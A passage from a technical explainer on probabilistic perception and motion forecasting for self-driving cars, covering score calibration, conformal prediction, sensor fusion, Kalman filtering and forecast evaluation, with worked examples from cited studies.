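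The rule only works with calibrated probabilities. For example, if a miss were as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.50, and the box behind the van would pass with its raw score of 0.60 but not with its true frequency of 0.40. Engineers also can't copy a threshold from one detector to another. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that suitable thresholds varied greatly, even between training runs of the same basic design. Lowering the threshold can't recover every object, either. Even with the lowest score they allowed, 0.001, Taylor and colleagues' detector failed to find 11 to 18% of the objects.

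### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

A probability of 0.40 can have two causes. The van may hide so much of the pedestrian that even a perfect detector couldn't be certain from this image, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the detector may have seen too few people behind vans in training, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More training examples would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, which also described a way to train a network to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

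The network outputs a standard deviation σ along with each coordinate of the box, and the training penalty is

error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the position is off by 1 m, the penalty is 1.31 for σ = 0.5 m, 0.50 for σ = 1 m and 0.82 for σ = 2 m. Training therefore favours a σ close to the size of the errors the network usually makes on similar objects. Ries and colleagues cite earlier work in which these estimates rose when objects were farther away, image quality was poor or one object hid another.

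Engineers often estimate uncertainty in the model with an ensemble. They train several networks on the same task from different random starting values and compare their answers. Five networks might score the thing behind the van at 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, or at 0.95, 0.20, 0.85, 0.35 and 0.65. The average is 0.60 both times, but the standard deviation is 0.01 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. The wider spread suggests that the training data wasn't enough to determine the answer. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses this kind of spread for stop signs, but only as a rough substitute for the true uncertainty.

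An ensemble is not always reliable, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. It also multiplies the computing time, although *GroupEnsemble* (2026) describes a version that needs only one pass through the network. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, an ensemble of six camera detectors had a slightly higher calibration error than a single uncorrected detector (9.1 points against 8.6) and a lower average precision (33 against 38). The researchers blame the step that combines the six sets of boxes, which often merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

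### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or a set of answers, rather than a single one, that is guaranteed to contain the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers want a 90% range for the position of a pedestrian's left edge. They run the detector on 99 labelled cases held out from training and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 m, the range for every new pedestrian is the detector's estimate plus or minus 0.4 m.

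If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank, by size, among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being no larger than 0.4 m. This holds however bad the detector is, though a bad detector will have wide ranges. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities.

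Ries and colleagues applied the method to camera detectors on three driving data sets. The range for each of a box's four sides could fail 10% of the time, so the method guaranteed only that at least 60% of the enlarged boxes would contain the whole object. The measured share was 69 to 75%. Ranges of fixed width were too wide for easy objects, so the team also tried ranges proportional to the estimated σ. On the KITTI data set, this raised the overlap between the enlarged boxes and the real ones from 75% to 80%, but lowered the share that contained the whole object from 75% to 72%.

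The guarantee holds on average over all cases. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it might not hold for every subgroup. If 5% of the objects are half-hidden pedestrians, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for more than 90% of objects overall. The ranges also don't help with objects the detector misses, because those objects have no box.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee. If the 99 cases come from sunny days and the new one from a snowy night, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order, and it will probably be among the largest. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations "all too common". Taylor and colleagues used a conformal method on images from clear days to set a detection threshold that would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed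 28 to 36%. Setting new thresholds on night images brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to brake for.

### How driving detectors do in bad weather

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how well score corrections survive such a shift. They trained the camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes, fitted the corrections on 40% of its validation scenes and tested them on the other 60%. They then repeated the test with artificial snow, fog, blur and other faults in the sensor data. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the ten classes, with a separate correction for each class:

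| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, with faults | Lidar, normal | Lidar, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Platt scaling | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Correcting the scores helped in every case, and the methods that can shift scores as well as stretch them did best. But the faults more than doubled the error left after isotonic regression, and nearly quadrupled it for lidar. The team also trained a model to estimate how closely an object query resembles those of correct detections in the training data, and used the estimate to adjust the scores. With the artificial faults, this lowered the camera detector's error only from 7.4 to 7.2. It helped more when they trained and corrected the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell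 from 5.1 to 3.6.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on about 12,400 clear daytime images from the BDD100K data set, then tested them on about 3,100 images from another data set, ACDC, taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. Fog made almost no difference, but average precision fell by 50 to 63% at night. The three YOLO detectors had a calibration error below 3 points in every condition. DETR's was 44 points in clear weather and 58 at night, though it was also by far the least accurate of the five, even in clear weather.

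A detector can have a low calibration error and still miss many people, as YOLO11m, the best of these, did at night. About 75% of its "person" boxes were correct in clear weather and 74% at night, so its scores were about as trustworthy at night. But it found only 36% of the people at night, compared with 55% in clear weather. The calibration error didn't rise because it is calculated only from the boxes that the detector draws.

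Unfamiliar objects pose the same problem. Both studies tested detectors only on classes they had learned, and a detector may draw no box around an object outside those classes. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) warns that detectors are often overconfident that a space without a box is safe to drive through, and calls the lack of methods for checking this a major safety gap.

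## Combining measurements over time and across sensors

In the last section, the detector's corrected score gave the object behind the van a 0.40 probability of being a pedestrian, based on a single moment. A camera that takes 20 images a second provides two more in the next tenth of a second, while the ego car travels 1.4 m. Lidar and radar add their own measurements. How much these additional measurements improve the estimate depends mainly on whether the errors are independent.

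### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 0.40 means odds of 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. Bayes' rule updates the odds when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a pedestrian is there) / (probability of the evidence if none is there)

This fraction is the likelihood ratio, which engineers can estimate from labelled recordings. Suppose the detector draws a "pedestrian" box in 70% of the frames that show a half-hidden pedestrian, and in 20% of the frames that show something similar, such as a signpost. Each box then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. Two more boxes raise the odds from 0.67 to 0.67 × 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 8.2, which is a probability of 8.2 / 9.2 ≈ 0.89.

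A frame without a box is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.80 ≈ 0.38, so one such frame would lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.20.

### When frames share an error

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely. But images taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical. If a signpost and the van's mirror together look like a person in one frame, they will probably look like one in the next two. A box in those later frames is then about as likely without a pedestrian as with one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

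The table compares three cases. In the middle case, once the detector has mistakenly drawn a box around a signpost, it does so again 65% of the time, so each new box has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.65 ≈ 1.08.

| Frames with a box | Independent errors | Errors that usually repeat | Errors that always repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

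In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) found persistent detector errors in the KITTI recordings of street traffic. For several frames in a row, a lidar detector reported a car beside the road where there seem to have been only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. Each detection had a score of just 0.15. Using simple assumed rates for other errors, Motro and Ghosh calculated that software treating four such detections as independent would give the car a 99.8% probability of existing.

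Missed detections can repeat too. In another recording, the detector lost a distant black car for three frames. If the car's probability of existing was 99.9% beforehand and the detector normally finds 95% of cars, treating the three misses as independent would cut that probability to 11%. Allowing for misses that persist from one frame to the next would reduce it only to 87.5%.

Motro and Ghosh wrote a tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame. For each object, it also estimates the probability that the detector can currently see the object and the probability that the object is real. The tracker keeps following suspected false objects instead of deleting them, and it raises the probability that an object is real if the object moves or stays visible from a new angle. They measured tracking accuracy with a score that starts at 100 and falls with every miss, false report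 or mixed-up identity. Following false objects raised the score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Allowing for persistent misses added at most 1.3 points.

Collecting more independent evidence takes time. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume as a rough guide in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* that images are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and largely uncorrelated after 10 m. At 14 m/s, collecting two more views 10 m apart would take 1.4 seconds. The car would then be 10 m from the van and would have to brake at 9.8 m/s², near the limit even on dry asphalt.

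### The Kalman filter

Bayes' rule also works for quantities such as distance. If the errors are bell-shaped and the motion follows a linear formula, the calculation reduces to a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps, which look like this for the distance to the pedestrian.

Half a second ago, the estimate was 37 m with a variance of 3.75. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The car has driven 7 m since then, so the filter predicts 30 m. The pedestrian may have moved as well, so the filter adds 0.25 to the variance, which makes 4. Now the lidar measures 28 m, with a variance of 1. The correction is:

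gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new distance = 30 + 0.8 × (28 − 30) = 28.4 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The result lies closer to the less uncertain lidar reading, and its variance is lower than either of the two it combines.

The new variance depends only on the noise figures that engineers chose, not on what the lidar measured. If the reading had been 20 m, the estimate would have been 22 m, but the variance would still have been 0.8. The independence trap therefore applies here too. If two detectors process the same laser points and the software enters both results as separate measurements, the variance drops to 0.44 even though the car has no new information.

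To check for this kind of overconfidence, engineers can square the difference between the measurement and the prediction and divide it by the sum of their variances, as Gammelli and colleagues explain. In the example this gives (28 − 30)² / 5 = 0.8. Over many steps the average should be about 1. If it is 4, the differences are typically twice as large as the variances imply.

The check can't detect a constant error. If a badly mounted lidar makes every distance 2 m too short, the predictions soon become too short by the same amount, and the differences between predictions and measurements look normal. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a separate monitor that combines sensor checks with plausibility checks to detect critical position and speed errors, whether temporary or permanent.

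Errors that grow from frame to frame are more dangerous, because trackers often calculate an object's speed from its changing position. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of repeated position errors that distort the estimated speed of an oncoming car and lead to a hazardous left turn. Suppose the oncoming car is 60 m away and travelling at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. If the tracker receives ten frames a second, and each frame places the car another 0.5 m too far away, the estimated speed will settle at 10 m/s and the predicted arrival will be in 6 seconds. The self-driving car might then begin a turn that takes 5 seconds, which is too long to finish before the other car arrives.

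### Assigning detections to tracked objects

A Kalman filter needs to know which object each measurement belongs to. Working this out is called data association. The usual method compares each new detection with the predicted position of every tracked object, and takes the uncertainty into account:

distance score = (measured position − predicted position)² / (variance of the prediction + variance of the measurement)

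Suppose the software is also tracking a cyclist, whom it predicts at 26.2 m with a variance of 0.25. The new detection at 28 m is closer to the cyclist's predicted position (1.8 m away) than to the pedestrian's (2 m away), but the cyclist's score is 1.8² / 1.25 ≈ 2.6 and the pedestrian's is 2² / 5 = 0.8. The software assigns the detection to the pedestrian because her predicted position was less certain, which makes a 2 m error more likely.

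Trackers also set a maximum score for a match, called a gate. With a gate of 9, the tracker won't match the pedestrian to a detection more than 6.7 m from her predicted position. If that detection fits no other object, the tracker may start a new track, its record of one object's positions and speed. Most trackers also assume that each object produces at most one detection per frame, and they don't let two tracks share a detection. When several assignments are plausible, a multiple-hypothesis tracker, such as the one by Motro and Ghosh, keeps more than one, each with a probability, until later frames make one clearly more likely.

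A wrong assignment corrupts the track as well as the current position. If the tracker assigns a detection of the cyclist, 3 m further into the road, to the pedestrian, she seems to have moved 3 m in a tenth of a second. The filter dampens the jump but now estimates that she is moving into the car's path, so the car may brake unnecessarily. The tracker can also make the opposite mistake and treat her next detection as a new object. It then eventually drops her old track, and the new one starts without a speed, so the software can't predict that she is about to cross. Lost tracking history was also one of the failures before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

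### Stanley's test for obstacles

Thrun and colleagues compared a fixed threshold with a probabilistic test on Stanley, their desert-race car. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead. The fixed rule, similar to Junior's, marked an obstacle where two nearby laser points differed in height by more than 15 cm. But the two points could come from different scans, and the car's estimate of its tilt drifted between scans. An error of 0.5° shifts a point 30 m away by 26 cm, so flat ground could look like a step. The rule misclassified 12.6% of the known drivable ground as obstacles.

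The team noticed that the height errors grew with the time between the two measurements. Points measured at almost the same moment share the same tilt error, which cancels when the software subtracts one height from the other. The new test therefore set the variance of the height difference proportional to the elapsed time and calculated the probability that the real difference exceeded the threshold.

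For example, suppose two points differ by 25 cm. If the scans were close together and the standard deviation is 3 cm, the probability that the real difference exceeds 15 cm is over 99.9%. With 16 times as much time between the scans, the standard deviation is 12 cm and the probability is about 80%. A test that requires 95% would mark an obstacle only in the first case, whereas the fixed threshold would mark one in both.

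False alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.002% of the drivable ground. The share of off-road ground marked as an obstacle hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the new test wasn't just marking fewer obstacles everywhere. Most of that off-road ground was flat, however, so this is only a rough measure of how many real obstacles the test found. The improvement also didn't come from the probabilities alone, because the team tuned the height threshold and the other constants on recordings, using the ground a human had driven over as examples of drivable terrain.

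The test relied on correct time stamps. During the race, the laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each, and the wrong time stamps put phantom obstacles on the map. Stanley swerved noticeably four times and once drove briefly on the bank beside the road.

### Combining different sensors

Different sensors should make different mistakes. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, they both miss the same pedestrian in only 0.01% of cases. Gottschalk and colleagues tested how independent networks' errors are, using small pictures of letters and everyday objects. Even between networks with different designs and separate training data, errors had a correlation of about 0.60. With that correlation, two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians would both miss the same one in about 0.6% of cases, 60 times as often as if their errors were independent.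 Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but didn't remove it.

How the software combines the sensors also affects whether the car can cope with losing one. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that software built to rely on camera, radar and lidar together may fail if mud covers the camera lens, even though the other two sensors still work. The alternative is to build separate channels, each good enough to drive with alone, such as one that uses only the camera and one that uses radar and lidar.

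Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) write in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion software often assumes faults in different sensors are independent. This is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected, but less so for timing and alignment faults. If lidar data arrives 0.1 seconds late and the software doesn't know it, a car moving at 14 m/s places a stationary pedestrian ahead 1.4 m too far away. Each sensor seems to work correctly on its own, and giving one of them less weight doesn't correct the offset.

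A tracker can also wrongly lower an object's probability of existing when a sensor doesn't detect it. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) describes a setup with 20 lidar updates between two radar detections. Suppose the radar has detected a car beyond the lidar's range, and the tracker gives the car a 99% probability of existing. If the tracker assumes that each lidar update has a 30% chance of detecting any car, each empty update multiplies the odds by 0.7. After 20 empty updates, the probability falls to 7%, even though the car was out of the lidar's range the whole time. Making the assumed detection rate depend on the object's location corrects this error.

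Adding a sensor can make tracking worse. When Motro and Ghosh added a sparse lidar to a camera-based tracker, the accuracy score fell from 42.6 to 33.4 because the tracker often matched laser points from other objects to cars the camera had detected. When the tracker also kept track of false objects, the score rose to 46.5.

### Networks that learn to combine measurements

The methods so far depend on assumptions written by an engineer, such as a likelihood ratio, a noise variance or a gate. A network can instead learn from recorded sequences how to combine measurements. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) describes trackers that pass the detector's object queries from one frame to the next. In one of them, Sparse4Dv3, an object keeps its identity for as long as its query produces a confident detection. These trackers need neither a separate assignment step nor a hand-written prediction of each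 object's motion. Waymo uses learned fusion commercially, combining camera, lidar and radar data over time in a network it calls the Sensor Fusion Encoder.

A network that combines camera and lidar features before applying any detection threshold can use evidence that a hand-written tracker never receives. If the camera's box for an object scores just below the threshold and the lidar returns only four points from it, a tracker that works with finished detections may get nothing from either sensor. The network can also learn from examples that consecutive frames repeat each other's errors, without anyone estimating by how much. But what it learns about those errors may not hold in conditions that were rare in the training data.

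Some designs replace only part of the hand-written filter. *CDKF-Track* (2026), a tracker for connected cars that share their detections, keeps the Kalman filter's cycle of predicting and correcting but uses neural networks to compute the gain and adjust the predicted motion. Engineers can still read a gain of 0.8 in such a system, but they can't derive it from two variances, as in 4 / (4 + 1), and check whether those variances are realistic.

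A fully learned network removes more of the checks. Unless developers train it to output predicted variances and assignments, they can't compare the variances with the surprises or inspect the assignments after a mistake. A failing sensor can also go unnoticed. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one it is, so the car may keep driving with less redundancy than its designers intended.

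Developers can add some checks outside the network. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking time stamps and frame order for software faults, and comparing the sensors with each other for alignment faults. They also published 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded sensor data for testing whether developers' monitors respond, although they haven't yet matched the severity levels to those of faults in real damaged sensors. At Waymo, other software can check the model's readable list of objects while the car drives. Such a check could catch an error in which a pedestrian's listed position jumps 5 m between two frames, but not one in which the network treats a pedestrian as part of the van in every frame.

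## Forecasting what other road users will do

In the last section, three camera frames with independent errors raised the probability that the object behind the van is a pedestrian to 0.89. The ego car will reach her in about two seconds, so the planner also needs to forecast where she will be by then. A hand-written rule can make this forecast, and it works well for many road users.

### Constant velocity

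The simplest rule assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction:

future position = current position + velocity × time

A forecast can assume that road users will keep their current speed and direction. A pedestrian 3 m from the self-driving car's lane and walking straight towards it at 1.5 m/s would then reach it in 2 seconds. If a road user brakes or accelerates steadily, the error in the predicted position grows with the square of the time. For a car ahead that brakes at 3 m/s², the forecast is off by about 0.4 m after half a second, 1.5 m after one second and 13.5 m after three.

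Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested the constant-velocity rule on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Its predictions for the next 4.8 seconds were off by 0.39 m on average, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 m for the two best neural networks of the time that predicted a single path. Each network was trained on four of the places and tested on the fifth, and the team found that the networks had learned the usual walking directions in their training places. Outside a hotel where most people walked in a different direction, one basic network was off by 2.91 m on average and the rule by 0.27 m.

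Most vehicles in the nuScenes recordings also move at nearly constant velocity over a short horizon, according to *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026). Turning is harder to forecast. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) forecast 49,787 nuScenes trajectories by assuming constant speed and heading. One forecast in ten was off by more than 29.7 m when the vehicle turned, compared with 20.2 m when it did not.

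Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared the rule with two learned forecasters, Trajectron++ and HAICU, on nuPlan, a set of recorded drives. Three seconds ahead, the rule's error was 1.35 m and the learned forecasters' errors were 0.81 and 0.91 m. Eight seconds ahead, the rule was more accurate, with an error of 9.07 m against 10.22 and 12.44 m. But the learned forecasters had trained on a different data set, so these figures probably understate how accurate they can be.

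The rule works well enough for a car cruising in its lane, and for almost any road user over the next half second. It fails for the pedestrian behind the van. Her velocity is zero, so the rule forecasts that she will stand there indefinitely.

### Why a single path fails

Suppose a car approaches a T-junction. Three seconds later, half of all such cars are 10 m to the left and half are 10 m to the right. A network that may give only one answer, *x* metres to the right, has an average squared error of

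0.5 × (*x* − 10)² + 0.5 × (*x* + 10)² = *x*² + 100

This is lowest at *x* = 0, so training pushes the network towards predicting a path straight ahead, into the building opposite. If 70% of the cars turn right, the best single prediction is 4 m to the right, where no car goes either. Reporting only the more likely turn would avoid the impossible path, but the planner would receive no information about the other 30%.

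### Several paths with weights

Learned forecasters predict several possible paths, usually from perception and map data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo forecaster that receives each road user's position, heading, speed and size over the past 5 seconds, along with the lines of the road and the recent state of the traffic lights. One part of the network turns these inputs into features, and another uses the features to generate motion for the next 11 seconds.

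Forecasters usually output a fixed number of paths for each road user, typically six. Each path has a weight, the probability that the road user will take it, and the weights add up to one (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025, *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*). As in Chai and colleagues' forecaster, each point on a path also has a margin of error.

Each training example contains only one future, the one that actually happened. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to that future, or negative log-likelihood. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, write it for weighted paths in this form:

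penalty = −ln [ sum over all paths *k* of *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ(*y*₁) × *p*ₖ(*y*₂) × … × *p*ₖ(*y*_T) ]

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of path *k*, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the recorded positions, and *p*ₖ is the density that the margin of error around path *k* gives to each position. The density is high near the path and low far from it.

Suppose that, for a single time step, the forecast has paths ending 10 m to the left, straight ahead and 10 m to the right, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 m. The car ends up 9 m to the right. This is one standard deviation from the right-hand path, so that path's density there is 0.242, and the other paths contribute almost nothing. The penalty is −ln(0.3 × 0.242) = 2.62. It would have been 1.93 if the right-hand path had a weight of 0.6, and 4.93 if it had a weight of 0.03.

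For a single example, the penalty is lower when the model puts more weight on what happened. But over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the weights match the true frequencies. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, as *DD-MDN* (2026) notes.

Many developers instead adjust only the path that came closest to the recording. This winner-takes-all training keeps the paths from all converging on the same manoeuvre, but Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that it also produces weights that carry little information. Even when paths are nearly identical, it selects only one, and a tiny change in the recording can decide which.

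Suppose 60% of cars turn right and 40% go straight, and the forecaster has three nearly identical right-turn paths and one straight path. Each right-turn path is the closest match about equally often, so each gets a weight of 0.2. The straight path has the highest weight, 0.4, even though a right turn is more likely. A planner that kept only the top path would prepare for the less likely manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues made the weights more informative without retraining the network.

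Knoche and colleagues tested how much the training penalty matters by training versions of one forecaster with different penalties. They then selected six new paths from each version's forecast distribution, choosing those that would give the smallest endpoint error if that distribution were correct. For the winner-takes-all version, the error on Waymo's recordings rose from 1.05 to 1.08 m, a sign that its distribution was wrong. For the best version trained on the full negative log-likelihood, the error fell from 1.22 to 1.02 m.

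### Motion as a sequence of tokens

Waymo's MotionLM (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) generates motion the way a language model generates text, one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and needs no fixed set of paths. Each token stands for a small movement over half a second, so an 8-second forecast takes 16 tokens. The vocabulary has 13 options for each of two directions, or 13 × 13 = 169 tokens. One token means "move as in the previous half second", so the forecast for a car at constant velocity repeats that token.

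At each step, the network uses the softmax function to give every token a probability, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then feeds the result back in and draws the next. The program repeats the whole process to produce hundreds of possible futures, then groups similar ones into six weighted paths. If the road user turns right in 150 of 500 sampled futures, the right turn gets a weight of about 0.30.

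The training penalty is again a negative logarithm, here of the probability the model assigns to each recorded token. Training therefore needs no rule for choosing among paths.

### Separate and joint forecasts

Suppose two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Half the time car A goes first, and half the time car B does. Separate forecasts would correctly give each car a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of waiting. But if the planner multiplies these probabilities as though the cars decided independently, it gets a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint forecast instead assigns probabilities to whole scenes, in this case 50% to A going while B waits and 50% to B going while A waits.

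Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since eight road users with six possible paths each have 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. MotionLM avoids this by generating everyone's motion together. Each road user's next token depends on everyone's earlier tokens, so if car A starts moving, car B can respond half a second later. The program draws all the tokens for a given half second independently of one another. Seff and colleagues consider this realistic because drivers usually need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes.

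They also trained a version in which the road users could not respond to each other. In its forecasts, road users overlapped, as if they had collided, 38% more often than in the joint version's. In one example, a turning car's forecast path ran through a crossing pedestrian.

### Measuring a forecast

Researchers usually evaluate forecasts by comparing the predicted paths with the ones road users took. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and recorded positions, and the final displacement error is the distance between them at the end of the forecast. When a model predicts several paths, researchers normally count only the closest one and call these errors minADE and minFDE. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no predicted path ends close enough to the true endpoint. The maximum distance allowed is 2 m in the Argoverse 2 benchmark, while in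 Waymo's it depends on the road user's speed.

None of these measures uses the weights. Suppose 5% of pedestrians who stand beside parked vans step out. Three forecasters give the same two paths, "stays" and "steps out", and differ only in their weights. In every case the correct path is off by 0.3 m and the wrong one by 3 m:

| Weight on stepping out | Error of the best path | Miss rate | Weighted error | Average of −ln(weight of the correct path) |
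|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 m | 0% | 0.44 m | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.3 m | 0% | 0.56 m | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.3 m | 0% | 1.65 m | 0.69 |

The best-path error and the miss rate are the same for all three forecasters, even though a planner using the one with 0.1% would hardly slow down. Baniodeh and colleagues also report a weighted error, which multiplies each path's error by its weight, but in this example it gives the overconfident forecaster a better score than the correct one. Only the negative logarithm gives the correct forecaster the best score.

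A best-of-several score also improves when a forecaster makes more guesses. Schöller and colleagues took the constant-velocity rule, randomly varied the walking direction and scored only the best of 20 samples. The random directions contained no information about the pedestrians, yet the average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 m. Two neural networks had larger errors with the same number of samples.

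Waymo's *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends mean average precision, which penalises forecasters for giving high weights to wrong paths, and presents it as a measure of calibration. But the weights affect this score only through their order across the data set, so halving every weight would leave the score unchanged.

### Whether the weights are right

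Engineers can check path weights for calibration the same way they check detector scores. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) says that calibration has received far less attention than other aspects of forecast uncertainty. It adds that forecasting models' uncertainty estimates are often too high in familiar situations and too low in new or complex ones.

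Some forecasting models produce fairly well-calibrated probabilities. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that the weights an early network gave its three predicted paths closely matched how often each path was the best of the three. This test is limited because even the best path may be far from what the car did. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) used two simple models to estimate whether a car would change lanes. Even without correction, their calibration errors were below 10 percentage points, and the better model's was below 6. Isotonic regression, the step function from the section on detectors, reduced both.

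Shah and colleagues checked whole distributions of positions and found calibration errors of 13 to 20 points for two learned forecasters, HAICU and Trajectron++, whose margins of error were generally too wide. They then let a planner use the forecasts in simulation, looking 8 seconds ahead. The planner scored 0.79 out of 1 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++, although HAICU had the larger displacement error. Shah and colleagues attribute the higher score to better calibration, but both forecasters had a calibration error of 13 points in this setting. HAICU did have a better negative log-likelihood, at 1.95 against 3.29. Forecasts also do better on this measure when their margins are narrow and in the right place.

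The largest recent test, *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers a different kind of forecaster, which generates video of possible futures. Eleven such models each generated 16 futures for each of 200 short recordings from Argoverse 2. The test then measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead in both the generated videos and the real one. If a model's probabilities are right, the real value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 17 values (16 generated and one real), so it should be the lowest or the highest in 2 / 17 = 11.8% of cases.

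The real value fell outside the range of the 16 generated values in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one recording, the car ahead braked, but it didn't brake in any of the best model's 16 futures. All eleven models underestimated their uncertainty, whereas Shah and colleagues' forecasters overestimated theirs. Engineers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every forecaster.

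This test pools many scenes, so it needs only one real future per scene. But Liu and colleagues prove that a forecaster would also pass if it ignored the scene and always drew from general traffic statistics. So they also checked accuracy, and nine of the eleven models did better than those statistics.

### More data and computing

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how Waymo's forecaster improves with scale. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million adjustable numbers, using about 447,000 hours of human driving. The training penalty fell steadily with more computing, approximately as a power law. With ten times as much computing, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For a given amount of computing, the best forecaster was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, which makes it easier to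 run in a car.

The gains carried over to driving. After the team briefly retrained the models to plan for the ego car, the larger ones failed in fewer simulated scenarios, where failing meant colliding or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. However, the training penalty fell more slowly at the largest scales. The team couldn't tell whether the models were approaching the limit of what anyone can predict or whether the data and inputs were limiting them.

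More data helps most if it contains rare cases. Marvi and colleagues note that large data sets such as Argoverse 2 consist mainly of driving straight in a lane. Waymo can also learn from the traffic around its cars. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that, for predicting a self-driving car's own motion, 10 miles of observing other road users are as useful as 2 to 3 miles of the car's recorded driving.

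Greater size doesn't always make up for other differences between models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a video model with 1 billion parameters produced better probabilities than models with 16 and 22 billion. The models differed in design and training data, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues compared models of the same design.

### Forecasts that depend on the ego car's plan

The planner needs a forecast of what other road users will do to choose a trajectory, but they react to the self-driving car, so the right forecast depends on the trajectory it chooses. In one example from Seff and colleagues, MotionLM's most likely forecast was that a pedestrian would cross the road. When they specified that a nearby car would turn, the model forecast that she would wait.

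One solution is to make a separate forecast for each trajectory the planner is considering. This takes more computing, and it can also confuse cause and effect. Suppose the ego car is waiting behind another car. In the recordings, the car in front almost always moves before the car behind it. A forecaster that receives the ego car's whole plan at once may therefore predict that the front car will drive off because the plan has the ego car moving forward. The plan then looks safe, although carrying it out would cause a rear-end collision.

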